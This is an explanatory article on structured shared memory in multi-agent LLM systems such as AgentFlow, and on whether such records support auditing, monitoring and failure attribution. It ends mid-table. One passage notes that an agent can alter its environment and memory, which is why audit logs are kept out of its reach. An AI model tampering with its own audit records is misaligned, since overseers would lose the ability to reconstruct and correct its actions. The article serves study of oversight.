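# Structured shared memory as an audit trail for multi-agent LLM tool use

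## What is a structured shared record, and what is it for?

A structured shared record is a log that several modules of a language-model system read and write while they work on one task. Each entry covers one turn and has fixed fields: the sub-goal, the tool, the command sent to it, the result, and a verdict on that result. The modules coordinate by reading and extending this record, so they need few or no direct messages to one another. Some designers also present it as an audit trail from which a person outside the system could work out what the system did and why, during the run or long afterwards.

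### Tokens, tool calls and the growing transcript

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. It handles both as tokens, integers that stand for short pieces of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, from September 2026, gives that model's window as 1 million tokens.

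To open a file or search the web, a model writes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code outside the model reads the call, runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. A program that works this way is called an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A run is one attempt at one task, from the user's request to the final answer.

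In the loop that Bolin describes, the model receives the whole transcript again at every turn, because each request stands alone and the model has no other access to what it did before. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. If every turn adds roughly the same amount of text, the total sent over a run grows with the square of the number of turns. Caching the unchanged prefix makes computation grow roughly linearly, according to Bolin, but doesn't shorten the prompt. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the figure probably counts the same history many times.

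### The same task, written two ways

Suppose a user asks how many days passed between the launches of Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2. A single agent with a search tool and a Python tool might leave a transcript like this invented one:

> The user wants the number of days between two launches. I shouldn't trust my memory for the dates, so I'll search. search("Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2 launch dates") Sputnik 1 lifted off on 4 October 1957. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November 1957 with the dog Laika aboard. October has 31 days, so the gap should be about a month, but I'll compute it. python("from datetime import date; print((date(1957,11,3) - date(1957,10,4)).days)") 30. That fits, so the answer is 30 days.

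A system with a structured record would store the same two turns as two entries:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal | Find both launch dates | Count the days between the dates |
| Tool | Web search | Python |
| Command | "Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2 launch dates" | Subtract 4 October 1957 from 3 November 1957 |
| Result | 4 October 1957; 3 November 1957 | 30 |
| Verdict | Valid, but not yet enough to answer | Valid, and enough to answer |

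Real transcripts have more structure than the invented one. Bolin's example stores each call and its output as labelled items that share an identifier, so a program can pair them up. But a transcript has no fixed place for the purpose of a step or the judgement on its result. These may appear in the model's prose or not at all. With the table, a program can extract every verdict without interpreting a sentence, and a person can quickly see why the run went on after the first turn. However, the table omits the rough check that the gap "should be about a month" and the reason for searching at all, because it has no field for either.

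### Four modules and the code around them

The record's fields match the division of work among modules. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFlow, a system with four modules. The planner sets the next sub-goal and picks a tool. The executor runs the tool. The verifier judges whether the result is valid and whether the record now holds enough to answer the question; if not, another turn begins. When the loop ends, the generator writes the final answer from the question and the accumulated record. Li and colleagues contrast this with a single model that reasons and calls tools over the full transcript, which they say scales poorly to long tasks and many tools.

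The work is divided by role, and one model can fill several roles. In the main AgentFlow experiments, all four modules start from the same small model (7 billion parameters), and only the planner receives further training. *AgentsCAD* (2026), a system that adapts part designs for 3D printing, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning and GPT-4o for checking.

A harness surrounds the modules. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all code that executes between model calls. This code parses and runs tool calls, formats the results, assembles the prompt, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds retries, stopping rules, budgets and permissions. The harness considerably affects results. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in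 the tokens they used per solved task. The harness also affects the record, because even when a model supplies the words of a sub-goal or a verdict, harness code puts them into fields, adds the tool's output and determines what the next prompt will contain.

### Blackboards, old and new

The idea of a common workspace is much older than language models. In a blackboard system, independent programs called knowledge sources cooperate by posting hypotheses and partial solutions to a shared store, the blackboard. Each source can work from the state of the problem on the blackboard, without any information about the other sources, and a control unit chooses which one runs next. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s, is usually cited as the ancestor of these systems. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combined evidence from separate sources through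 a central store and a scheduler.

Researchers revived blackboards with language models in 2025. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) built LbMAS, which they call the first blackboard system made of LLM agents. Its agents include a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a decider and experts that the system generates for each question. In every round a control unit, itself a language model, reads the blackboard and selects agents. Each selected agent receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and posts its output back. Agents communicate only through the blackboard, which has a public space and private spaces for settling disputes.

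LLM agents commonly have their own memory. In the survey *Beyond Self-Talk*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish short-term memory, which holds the current conversation, from long-term memory, which lasts across sessions. Han and Zhang replaced these individual memories with the blackboard. Their system, LbMAS, averaged 81.7% accuracy over six benchmarks, against 80.6% for the best of the fixed multi-agent systems they compared it with. The lead is small, but it suggests that one shared store can replace many private ones.

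Another LbMAS agent, the cleaner, deletes useless or redundant messages, which keeps prompts short and the discussion on topic. This means that LbMAS's shared memory is not append-only. In an append-only memory, modules can add items but never change or remove earlier ones. The cleaner may delete a message that someone later needs to find out why the planner went wrong in the first round. Nakamura and colleagues, who built Terrarium to study attacks on groups of agents, made its blackboards append-only. They say they did this for simplicity, and their general design still allows erasing.

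Other revivals differ in how much freedom they give the modules. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), a main agent posts requests and the other agents choose whether to respond. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for programming contests, keeps parsed constraints, candidate strategies, counterexamples and repair notes on its blackboard and uses a search algorithm to pick the next action. AgentsCAD runs its modules in a fixed order over a single shared object. AgentFlow is closest to this last design. It runs its modules in a set sequence and adds one regular entry per turn.

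### One record, three jobs

Designers use such a record in three ways. First, it serves as the models' working memory, since the planner chooses its next action from the question, the available tools and the record so far. Second, it gives people a history for debugging a run or explaining its outcome. Third, it lets people change what the planner acts on by striking out a false result or adding a forgotten constraint. Harness code can also intervene by applying rules to the record. For example, AgentsCAD skips its modification and verification phases when the reasoning module has posted no concerns about printing.

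These uses conflict. A reader who does not yet know what went wrong wants everything kept, but models often work better with less context. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the number of tokens rises, and recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens sufficient for the task. Intervention also requires changing what the models will read next, while a history is of little use if anyone can overwrite it.

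Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, observed this in four large open models that answered hard questions by searching. As the transcript grew, accuracy dropped sharply, and the models gave up or offered explicitly uncertain answers long before the context window was full. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 got 35% of questions right with its full transcript and 54% when it could hand sub-tasks to helpers that returned only summaries. Part of that gain comes from extra tool calls, which rose from an average of about 22 to 57. Xia and colleagues think a shorter context keeps the model searching when it would otherwise have quit.

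The rule has exceptions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models bookkeeping tasks, such as tracking several account balances. With each doubling of the number of steps, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 when the history was shortened and by 0.44 when it was kept in full. The tasks were synthetic and most of the models were old or small (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku among them), so the results may be weak evidence about current systems. *EdgeBench* (2026) is harder to dismiss. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and with a 1-million-token window on 42 long tasks, keeping the files and harness state outside the prompt the same. The larger window scored higher at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, stays focused across millions of tokens, and that the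 model's own notes still improve its work.

So the right amount of the record to include in a prompt depends on the model and the task, and less is not always better. The record's uses still conflict, because the prompt that best suits the next step includes only part of the record, and an investigator may need the rest.

### The full log and the view

The usual remedy is to separate the full log from the views given to models. The full log is the complete history of a run, kept outside the prompt. A view is the part or summary of that history that a model receives at a given turn. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes this separation in Google's Agent Development Kit. A session stores every message, tool call, result and error as a structured event. For each model call, the harness filters these events, converts them into the model's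 input format and builds a fresh prompt, which it discards afterwards.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the same distinction for a hosted agent service, under the heading "The session is not Claude's context window". The session is an append-only log, and the harness can fetch any range of events from it, such as the few just before a particular action. If the harness replaces old messages in the prompt with a summary (compaction), the originals can be recovered only if they have been stored. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log records every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed from it at any point.

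A log stored outside the prompt can still be incomplete. Google's kit writes its summaries back into the session and then allows the system to prune the raw events they summarize. Shah and Kathrotia want the audit log kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify, because an agent can alter its environment and its persistent memory, and because rolling a run back to an earlier state cuts off part of the session history. Even with a complete list of events, an investigator cannot tell what was in the planner's context at turn 12 unless the harness also stored that context or can rebuild it exactly.

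A shared record like AgentFlow's is a view, because the planner reads it, but its designers also present it as the account of the run, which would make it a log. Li and colleagues say that it enables "transparent state tracking, controllable behavior, and bounded context growth", and they offer these as consequences of the design. The ten benchmarks on which they test AgentFlow measure whether its answers are correct, which they can be even if the record explains little.

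Each claim needs a more precise definition before evidence can count for or against it. Transparency would mean that a reader can tell from the record alone what the system did at each turn and on what grounds. Controllability would mean that a person or a rule can change the course of a run through the record, with the intended effect. A record that the planner may disregard would not qualify, even if people can read it. Bounded context would mean that the prompt stays under some limit however many turns the run takes. Growing more slowly than a raw transcript is a weaker property. If the record gains an entry every turn, the prompt will keep growing unless something shortens the record or leaves parts of it out of the prompt.

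## How does a planner, executor and verifier loop write its record?

AgentFlow's record is mostly text that ordinary code extracts from language models' replies and files under fixed headings. Li and colleagues published the design in October 2025, and their project page, *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization* (2026), lists the paper as an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The appendix contains the prompts for all four modules, a sample of the memory and the rules for filling it, so a reader can trace a sentence from a model's reply into the record.

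### One turn of the loop

Li and colleagues treat a run as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each turn the system is in some state, the planner picks an action, and a new state follows. The state consists of the user's query q, the toolset K and Mᵗ, the memory as it stands before turn t. M¹ therefore comes from the query alone. The planner receives no separate transcript, so anything that happened at turn 2 can influence its choice at turn 5 only through the memory.

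Five formulas describe the loop:

```
Planner:     aᵗ ~ π(aᵗ | q, K, Mᵗ)
Executor:    eᵗ ~ E(eᵗ | aᵗ, K)
Verifier:    vᵗ ~ V(vᵗ | q, eᵗ, Mᵗ)
Memory:      Mᵗ⁺¹ = f_mem(Mᵗ, aᵗ, eᵗ, vᵗ)
Generator:   o ~ G(o | q, Mᵀ)
```

Here a is the planner's action, e the result of running the tool, v the verdict, o the final answer and T the last turn. "~" means the output is drawn at random, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. Only the memory line uses "=", because the memory update is deterministic.

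The harness gives the planner a prompt containing the query, a description of each tool and the earlier steps from memory. The planner replies with a justification for its choice of tool, the context that the tool will need, a sub-goal and the tool's name. It may choose only one tool per turn. The planner copies the context from its prompt and does not search memory, although the formal description says that it "retrieves relevant context from memory".

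In the executor, a model turns the sub-goal into a Python command of the form `execution = tool.execute(...)`, and code then runs it. The model receives the query, the sub-goal, the tool's description and the planner's context, but not the memory. In the Sputnik example, if the planner leaves the launch dates out of that context at turn 2, the executor cannot look them up.

AgentFlow has five tools. One searches Google, one searches Wikipedia and one reads a given web page. Python Coder writes and runs short programs, and Base Generator is the same 7-billion-parameter model answering from its training. So the result eᵗ often also comes from a model. The page-reading tool, for example, cuts a page into overlapping chunks of about 200 words, picks the ten closest in meaning to the query and has a model summarize them. It returns a single string, which the memory receives as the result.

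The verifier judges whether the result is valid and whether the memory is sufficient, but records both judgements in a single bit, with 0 for another turn and 1 for stopping. An invalid result and a valid result with insufficient memory therefore both produce a 0, and a reader can distinguish them only from the verifier's accompanying prose. Most of the prompt is about sufficiency. The verifier must check whether any part of the query remains unanswered, whether the steps contradict one another, whether any information might be hallucinated, and whether an unused tool could supply what is missing. It must end its reply with either "Conclusion: STOP" or "Conclusion: CONTINUE".

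When the verifier stops the loop or the run reaches its turn limit, the generator reads the memory and writes a short summary of the process, followed by the answer. The summary is a fifth piece of model-written text about the run, added after the record is complete.

### From a reply to an entry

In AgentFlow's format, the first turn of the Sputnik run would look roughly like this (the wording is invented, the field names are AgentFlow's):

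```
"Action Turn 1": {
  "Tool Name": "Google Search",
  "Sub-Goal": "Find the launch dates of Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2.",
  "Command": "execution = tool.execute(query='Sputnik launch dates')",
  "Result": "Sputnik 1: 4 October 1957. Sputnik 2: 3 November 1957.",
  "Verification Status": "Both dates are present. The number of days
     between them is missing. Conclusion: CONTINUE"
}
```

The query appears once, above the first entry. Each later turn adds another block with the same fields.

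The harness fills these fields using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. It takes the text after "Sub-Goal" and "Tool Name" from the planner's reply. It takes the command line that begins with `execution = tool.execute(` from the executor's reply, and also saves the value of the query inside that command. It copies the tool's output into the Result field without any matching. It takes a brief analysis and the conclusion from the verifier's reply. No field holds the planner's justification or the context the planner prepared for the tool.

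Li and colleagues call the planner's pattern "relatively permissive". This is sensible for a small model that may not follow a format exactly, because a strict pattern would reject usable replies. But a pattern can only locate a label, so it can't check whether the words after "Sub-Goal" describe what the command goes on to do. A program that later reads the record will find a well-formed entry whether or not they do.

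The executor is prompted to make "at least one" call to the tool and must assign the output of every call to the same variable, `execution`. The description of the pattern, however, mentions a single command line. Li and colleagues don't explain how an entry represents a command with two calls, or one with preparatory lines before the call. This makes no difference for the simple searches in their examples. With longer commands, anyone repeating a step from the record would first need to know whether the stored command was complete.

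The entry also doesn't record which model produced each field. This hardly matters in the main experiments, where all four modules start from the same model. But *AgentFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the README for the released code, explains how to give each module a different model. A sub-goal and the verdict on it could then come from models of very different ability, and the entry wouldn't show the difference.

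### What "deterministic" covers

Li and colleagues describe the memory as "an explicit and deterministic record of the reasoning process". "Deterministic" applies to the update function f_mem, not to the action, result or verdict it takes as input. Given the same old memory, action, result and verdict, f_mem always produces the same new memory.

The formula for the probability of a whole run makes this clear:

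```
p(all aᵗ, eᵗ, vᵗ, and o | q, K) =
   [ product over t = 1 … T of
       π(aᵗ | q, K, Mᵗ) · E(eᵗ | aᵗ, K) · V(vᵗ | q, eᵗ, Mᵗ) ]
   · G(o | q, Mᵀ)
```

Each turn contributes three factors, one each for the planner's choice, the tool's result and the verdict, and the generator contributes a final one. The memory update has no factor because the other outcomes determine it. All the other steps can vary between runs. Li and colleagues ran the planner at a sampling temperature of 0.7 in their tests to encourage varied solutions. That setting lets a model depart fairly often from its most probable wording. Web pages and search rankings also change from day to day. Two runs on the same question can therefore leave quite different records.

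Because the update is deterministic, anyone who has saved the actions, results and verdicts can recompute the memory and compare it with the stored copy. Determinism also means that no model rewrites the history between turns, whereas the cleaner agent in LbMAS can delete messages. Li and colleagues describe their update as "sequentially stacking" information from each step. This suggests that old entries stay unchanged, although they state no rule against changing them.

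However, determinism does not make the record accurate. If the search tool returned 3 December as the launch date of Sputnik 2, f_mem would store that wrong date as reliably as the right one. Calling the memory a record of "the reasoning process" also claims more than the mechanism supports, because the function only copies what the modules wrote in certain labelled places. No property of the copying can show whether those words reflect how a model arrived at its choice.

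### What the published descriptions leave unsettled

The formulas, the sample memory and the prompts are inconsistent about when the harness writes an entry. In the main text, the memory changes only "if vᵗ = 0", which means the run will continue. The project page repeats this condition. If the harness followed it literally, it would never record the last turn. The generator reads Mᵀ, the memory before the last turn, so it would answer without the last result. After a run with only one tool call, it would have only the query.

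The system almost certainly doesn't work this way, and the condition in the main text is probably loose wording. The generator probably reads the memory after the last update, which would be Mᵀ⁺¹ in this notation. The sample memory in the appendix ends with an entry whose verdict is STOP, and the training pseudocode there updates the memory at every turn before checking whether to end the loop. In one published run on the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, the generator also gives the same expression that the run's only search had returned.

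In the formula, and in the conference slides by Li and colleagues, the verifier receives the new result as a separate input, but its prompt has slots only for the query, the tools and the memory. Unless the verifier judges a result it can't see, the harness must write the tool name, sub-goal, command and result to memory first, then add the verdict once the verifier has replied. The update would then happen in two stages, while the formula has one. If the system crashed between them, the last entry would have no verdict, and a reader might take the blank for a missing judgement when the verifier had never run.

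In defining f_mem, Li and colleagues also write that it records "contextual details such as time, turn index, and error signals". The sample gives the turn index in each entry's heading but has no field for time or errors. Adding a time field would slightly complicate the claim of determinism, because the clock is not among the four inputs of f_mem. Two updates with identical inputs would produce different memories if they happened at different times.

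Errors are recorded as ordinary text in the Result field. In one run from the slides, the system had to look up the identification number of a fungal order, Helotiales, and compute the check digit the number would have as an ISBN. The untrained planner found the number, 100370510, at its second turn. At the third, Python Coder returned the message "name 'isbn' is not defined". The planner then tried nearly the same thing six more times and never reached the answer, which is 3. A person can easily see from the entries that the run was stuck. But a program counting failed calls would have to search the results for phrases that sound like errors, because failed and successful calls fill the same field.

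The status of the initial plan is also unclear. In the slides, the planner's inputs include an analysis of the query, a global goal and a list of required skills. The generator's prompt has a slot for an "initial analysis", and the verifier's instructions refer to one but don't include it. The sample memory has no field for any of this. If such an analysis guides the later turns, a reader of the record sees the steps but not the plan they followed.

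### What OctoTools stored

An earlier system, *OctoTools* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, February 2025), did keep that plan. It shares three authors and much of its structure with AgentFlow. A planner writes a high-level plan for the query, then chooses a tool and a sub-goal at each step. An executor turns each choice into a command and runs it. A context verifier decides whether to continue, and a summarizer writes the answer. The framework trains none of these modules.

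OctoTools stores each step as a triple, sₜ := (aₜ, oₜ, rₜ), where aₜ is the planner's action, oₜ the command and rₜ the result. (AgentFlow uses o for the final answer instead.) The first item, s₀, comes from the high-level plan. The summarizer reads the full sequence, from s₀ to the last step.

| Part of the run | In OctoTools' stored steps | In AgentFlow's sample memory |
|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | Yes, as s₀ | No |
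| Sub-goal and tool | Yes | Yes |
| Context prepared for the tool | Yes, within the action | No |
| Command | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | No | Yes |

*OctoTools* illustrates the missing verdict with a worked example in which the system counts baseballs in a picture. The planner picks an object detector, the executor runs it on the image, and the detector returns a list of boxes with confidence scores, including one of 0.69. The context verifier then comments that the results contain no inconsistencies or ambiguities and concludes "STOP". The formal definition of a stored step leaves out that comment, so someone reading the triples could tell that the run ended there, but not that the verifier had found no problem with a detection that scored 0.69. AgentFlow's extra field improves on this by keeping the stated reasons for stopping next to the result they refer to.

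Lu and colleagues tested OctoTools on 16 benchmarks. On average, it scored 9.3 percentage points higher than GPT-4o alone, and up to 10.6 points higher than three other agent frameworks with the same tools. Accuracy was 57.4% with every tool switched on, 3.5 points higher than with only the basic tool, and rose to 58.9% when an algorithm chose a subset for each task. These comparisons show that the tools help, but they don't show how much the stored steps contribute. Lu and colleagues also report that users of an interactive demo praised the system's transparency. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that users could work out from the display why a run failed.

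### What training rewards

AgentFlow's main advance over OctoTools is that its planner learns while the whole system runs. For each training question, Li and colleagues let the system make eight attempts. GPT-4o compares each final answer with the known correct one and awards 1 or 0, and every planner action in the attempt receives that same reward. The training method, Flow-GRPO, then measures each attempt against its group:

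```
A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every action in a successful attempt scores about +1.73 and every action in a failed one about −0.58. Training makes the planner more likely to repeat actions with positive scores and less likely to repeat the others. The objective also penalizes the planner for drifting too far from its starting model. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, the planner has no difference between attempts to learn from.

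This reward doesn't depend on whether the record is accurate, because GPT-4o is instructed to isolate the final answer and ignore all reasoning steps. If a run has a misleading sub-goal at turn 2 but ends with a correct answer, turn 2 still receives full reward, whereas a run that describes each step faithfully but gets the arithmetic wrong receives none. Training may still favor accuracy indirectly, since the planner has to read its own earlier sub-goals and a misleading one could lead it to a wrong answer. But this applies only where an error in the record would make the final answer wrong. The verifier's weights stay frozen, so training doesn't make its verdicts more reliable either.

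### Results, and what they can be credited to

The most useful comparison for testing the architecture fairly is with AutoGen, a framework in which agents work together through conversation. Li and colleagues ran it with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Search covers four sets of multi-step factual questions. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, and only its text questions are included here. Mathematics covers three tests and science covers two.

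| System | Search | GAIA | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 15.5 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| AutoGen | 42.4 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 57.0 |
| AgentFlow, untrained planner | 47.2 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| AgentFlow, trained planner | 57.3 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 63.5 |

Before training, AgentFlow leads AutoGen by 10.9 points on GAIA, is level with it in mathematics, and is slightly behind in science. Its 4.8-point lead on search comes almost entirely from one benchmark, 2Wiki, where it scored 60.0 and AutoGen 44.0. On the other three search benchmarks, its margin ranges from −1.2 to +3.3 points. Li and colleagues tested a random sample of 100 2Wiki questions, so even a 16-point gap is quite uncertain. Overall, the untrained design looks somewhat better than AutoGen's on tasks that require looking things up, and no better elsewhere.

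Training added much more, with gains of 10.1 points on search, 15.9 on GAIA and 19.8 in mathematics. The gains in Li and colleagues' abstract, such as 14.9 points on search, compare the trained version with the best tool-using rival built on a 7-billion-parameter model, which for search is the untrained AutoGen. They therefore combine the effects of architecture and training. On search, the trained version scored 8.2 points higher than GPT-4o on its own, which scored 49.1%.

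The *AgentFlow* README lists the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, as the validation set for training, but AIME 2024 is also one of the ten benchmarks. If Li and colleagues chose the final planner by its validation score, its rise from 16.7% to 40.0% on that benchmark would somewhat overstate the improvement. The other two mathematics tests also improved, from 47.4% to 61.5% and from 31.0% to 53.0%, so most of the gain in mathematics doesn't depend on the AIME score. These are 2025 results for a small model, and larger models may depend less on this kind of training.

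None of the experiments isolates the effect of the memory, so the gains can't be credited to the structured record. The comparison with AutoGen changes the modules, the prompts, the stopping rule and the form of the shared history at once. In their other tests, Li and colleagues vary the planner's training, the model size, the maximum number of turns and the model inside the tools, but keep the memory format the same. To measure the memory's contribution, they could have kept the planner and tools fixed and replaced the structured entries with a raw transcript, or removed the verdict field and measured the change in accuracy.

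The planner experiments show that a tidy record can come from good or bad planning. Over six of the benchmarks, the untrained planner averaged 38.5%. Replacing it with GPT-4o added 5.8 points. Training the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's runs lowered the average by 19.0 points, to about 19.5%, while training it with Flow-GRPO instead raised the average by 17.2 points, to about 55.7%. All four versions filled in the same fields from the same kinds of replies, using the same patterns.

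## What can a reader establish from the record?

The runs in Li and colleagues' appendix allow a small test of the claim that AgentFlow's record is transparent. A reader can see what the system did at each turn and can often find the mistake, but it is much harder to work out why the system took a given step.

### Two runs on the same puzzle

In Game of 24, the system must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic into an expression that equals 24. For 1, 1, 1 and 13, one solution is (13 − 1) × (1 + 1). AgentFlow with its untrained planner failed on this puzzle after eight turns:

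| Turn | Tool | Expression in the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python Coder | 1 × (13 − 1 − 1) | 11 |
| 2 | Python Coder | (1 + 1 + 1) × 13 | Error: unexpected indent |
| 3 to 8 | No matching tool | None | None |

The verifier then stopped the run, and the generator answered that (1 + 1 + 1) × 13 equals 24. It equals 39.

The sub-goal in every turn was to generate and test all possible combinations of the numbers. But the code in the first result tests a single expression, and no other code ran successfully. The final answer is the expression from turn 2, which the system tried and failed to test. So the generator probably copied an untested guess from the record. A developer could learn all this from the entries alone in a minute or two.

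The six empty turns are harder to explain because the entries don't contain the planner's reply. The planner may have misspelled a tool's name, wrapped extra words around it or named no tool at all. Looser name matching would fix the first two problems, but the third calls for a better prompt or more training. A reader can't tell from the entries which fix to try.

With the trained planner, AgentFlow solved the puzzle in one turn by looking up the answer instead of computing it. It searched Google for "[1, 1, 1, 13] arithmetic expression to get 24", and the search tool returned a correct expression. The verifier then stopped the run, and the generator repeated the expression. The published search result is a full sentence with no link, so it is unclear whether someone had posted the solution online or the search service had composed it.

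An accuracy score records these two runs only as a 0 and a 1. Training raised AgentFlow's Game of 24 score from 31% to 53%, and some of that gain may come from searching rather than from better arithmetic by the planner, which the score alone would not show. The Tool Name field makes this easy to check, because a program can count the tools across all stored runs. Li and colleagues published such a count for MedQA, a set of medical questions, where training cut Google Search from 66.2% of tool calls to 10.9%.

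A reader can also catch mistakes that the verifier missed. On the numbers 1, 1, 6 and 9, the untrained planner's first call returned (6 × 9) − ((1 + 1) × 15) = 24. The arithmetic is right, but 15 isn't one of the four numbers, and the verifier stopped the run anyway. The result includes the code that Python Coder wrote, so a reader can find the stray 15 by comparing that code with the query. The trained planner solved the puzzle properly at its fourth turn, when it found (1 + 1) × 9 + 6 by trying combinations in Python. It later searched the web for confirmation. The benchmark counts the trained planner's two successes equally, although one came from calculation and the other from a search.

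Li and colleagues shortened these runs for publication and mixed in their own comments, such as that the generator "incorrectly concludes" its answer. They also print only one verdict per run, although the memory format has one per turn. The stored entries presumably contain more, including seven earlier verdicts from the failed run that might show whether the verifier detected the repetition.

### Five conditions for an audit

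Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out more generally what an investigator needs from a record. They imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. An investigator then has to establish what the agent did, whether it followed the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues write the conclusion as a verdict with five parts:

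```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

s   the action under investigation
c   the context in which it happened
ν   whether it complied with a stated policy
r   the component, or chain of components, responsible
σ   the protection of the record against later changes
```

Each part depends on one property of the record. The last column of this table applies the five properties to AgentFlow's sample memory.

| Property | Investigator's question | AgentFlow's sample memory |
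|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Tool, command and result for every turn |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Order of turns; a retry looks like any other turn |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Only for rules about the stored fields |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The module, but not the model or person behind it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | No stated protection |

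Nian and colleagues propose measures for each property. For action recoverability, they measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists every database call without its arguments scores well on the first measure but badly on the second.

AgentFlow does well on both for tool calls. In one published run, the untrained planner first tried to read a web page about a 1960s television documentary and got nothing useful back. A reader can see why from the stored command, where the address ends in "your_video_id", a placeholder that no module had replaced with a real value. A reader with a log of only the tool's name and its reply might have blamed the website.

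Lifecycle coverage concerns the stages of a run, such as retries, approvals and handoffs. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. If the record contains only the database query and the sent email, an investigator can't tell this run from one in which the agent sent the email on its first attempt. Evidence integrity matters for all the other properties because an investigator can't rely on entries that someone may have altered. Nian and colleagues grade it from no protection to digitally signed entries.

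Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its record reaches chosen thresholds on these measures for a given set of policies. So a record may be sufficient for one company's rules but not for another's. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds and have not yet fully audited a deployed system, so for now the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a score.

### Rules that a record can't decide

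The framework's formal result concerns policy checkability. Nian and colleagues restrict it to structural rules, which a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires a user's prior approval. When someone checks such a rule against a record, there are three possible outcomes. The run complied, the run broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. They write the last outcome as ⊥. Their Proposition 1 gives a condition for it:

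```
F_π = the fields needed to decide rule π
S_π = the steps whose recorded fields could help to decide it
      (there must be at least one)

If some field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π,
then π(record) = ⊥
```

Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice. If the format lacks a field needed to decide a rule, recording more turns won't make that rule decidable.

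A reader can check whether AgentFlow called only its five listed tools, because Li and colleagues published the list and the entry for each call names the tool used. Both runs on the arithmetic puzzle 1, 1, 1 and 13 comply with this rule. Turns 3 to 8 of the failed run name no valid tool, but they contain no call either. A program could check thousands of runs in this way. It could also check compliance with a rule banning web searches on arithmetic puzzles, which the successful run would have broken.

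Suppose the rule is that a person must approve every call. AgentFlow's entry has no field for approval, so a reader can't tell from the record whether a run that contains a call followed the rule. The design has no approval step, so probably nobody could have approved anything, but a reader has to know the code to infer this. If a company added an approval button without changing the memory format, the record would look the same.

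The proposition assumes that the rule depends on every field in F_π. For example, the failed run made no web searches, so it complied trivially with a rule that a person must approve each one, even though that rule seems to need an approval field. Having a field also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. If a faulty harness ran a different tool from the one it recorded, checking the Tool Name field would not reveal the error.

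Recording a missing field need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program from their own group that intercepts each tool call and records whether it allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person to decide. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model usually takes to reply.

### Finding the step that went wrong

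An investigator may know what happened at every step and still not know which step made the run fail. Failure attribution means naming that step and the module responsible for it. Researchers often test it on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A managing agent assembled the team automatically in 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with an orchestrator, a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. Human annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

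Who&When tested three ways of using a language model to investigate a log: reading the whole log at once, judging the steps one by one, and repeatedly narrowing the search to one half of the log. The best method named the exact step at fault 14.2% of the time. In a run of ten steps, a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

Deng and colleagues reran these methods with three newer models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and compared them with their own method, DeFA. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three models, in percent.

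| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
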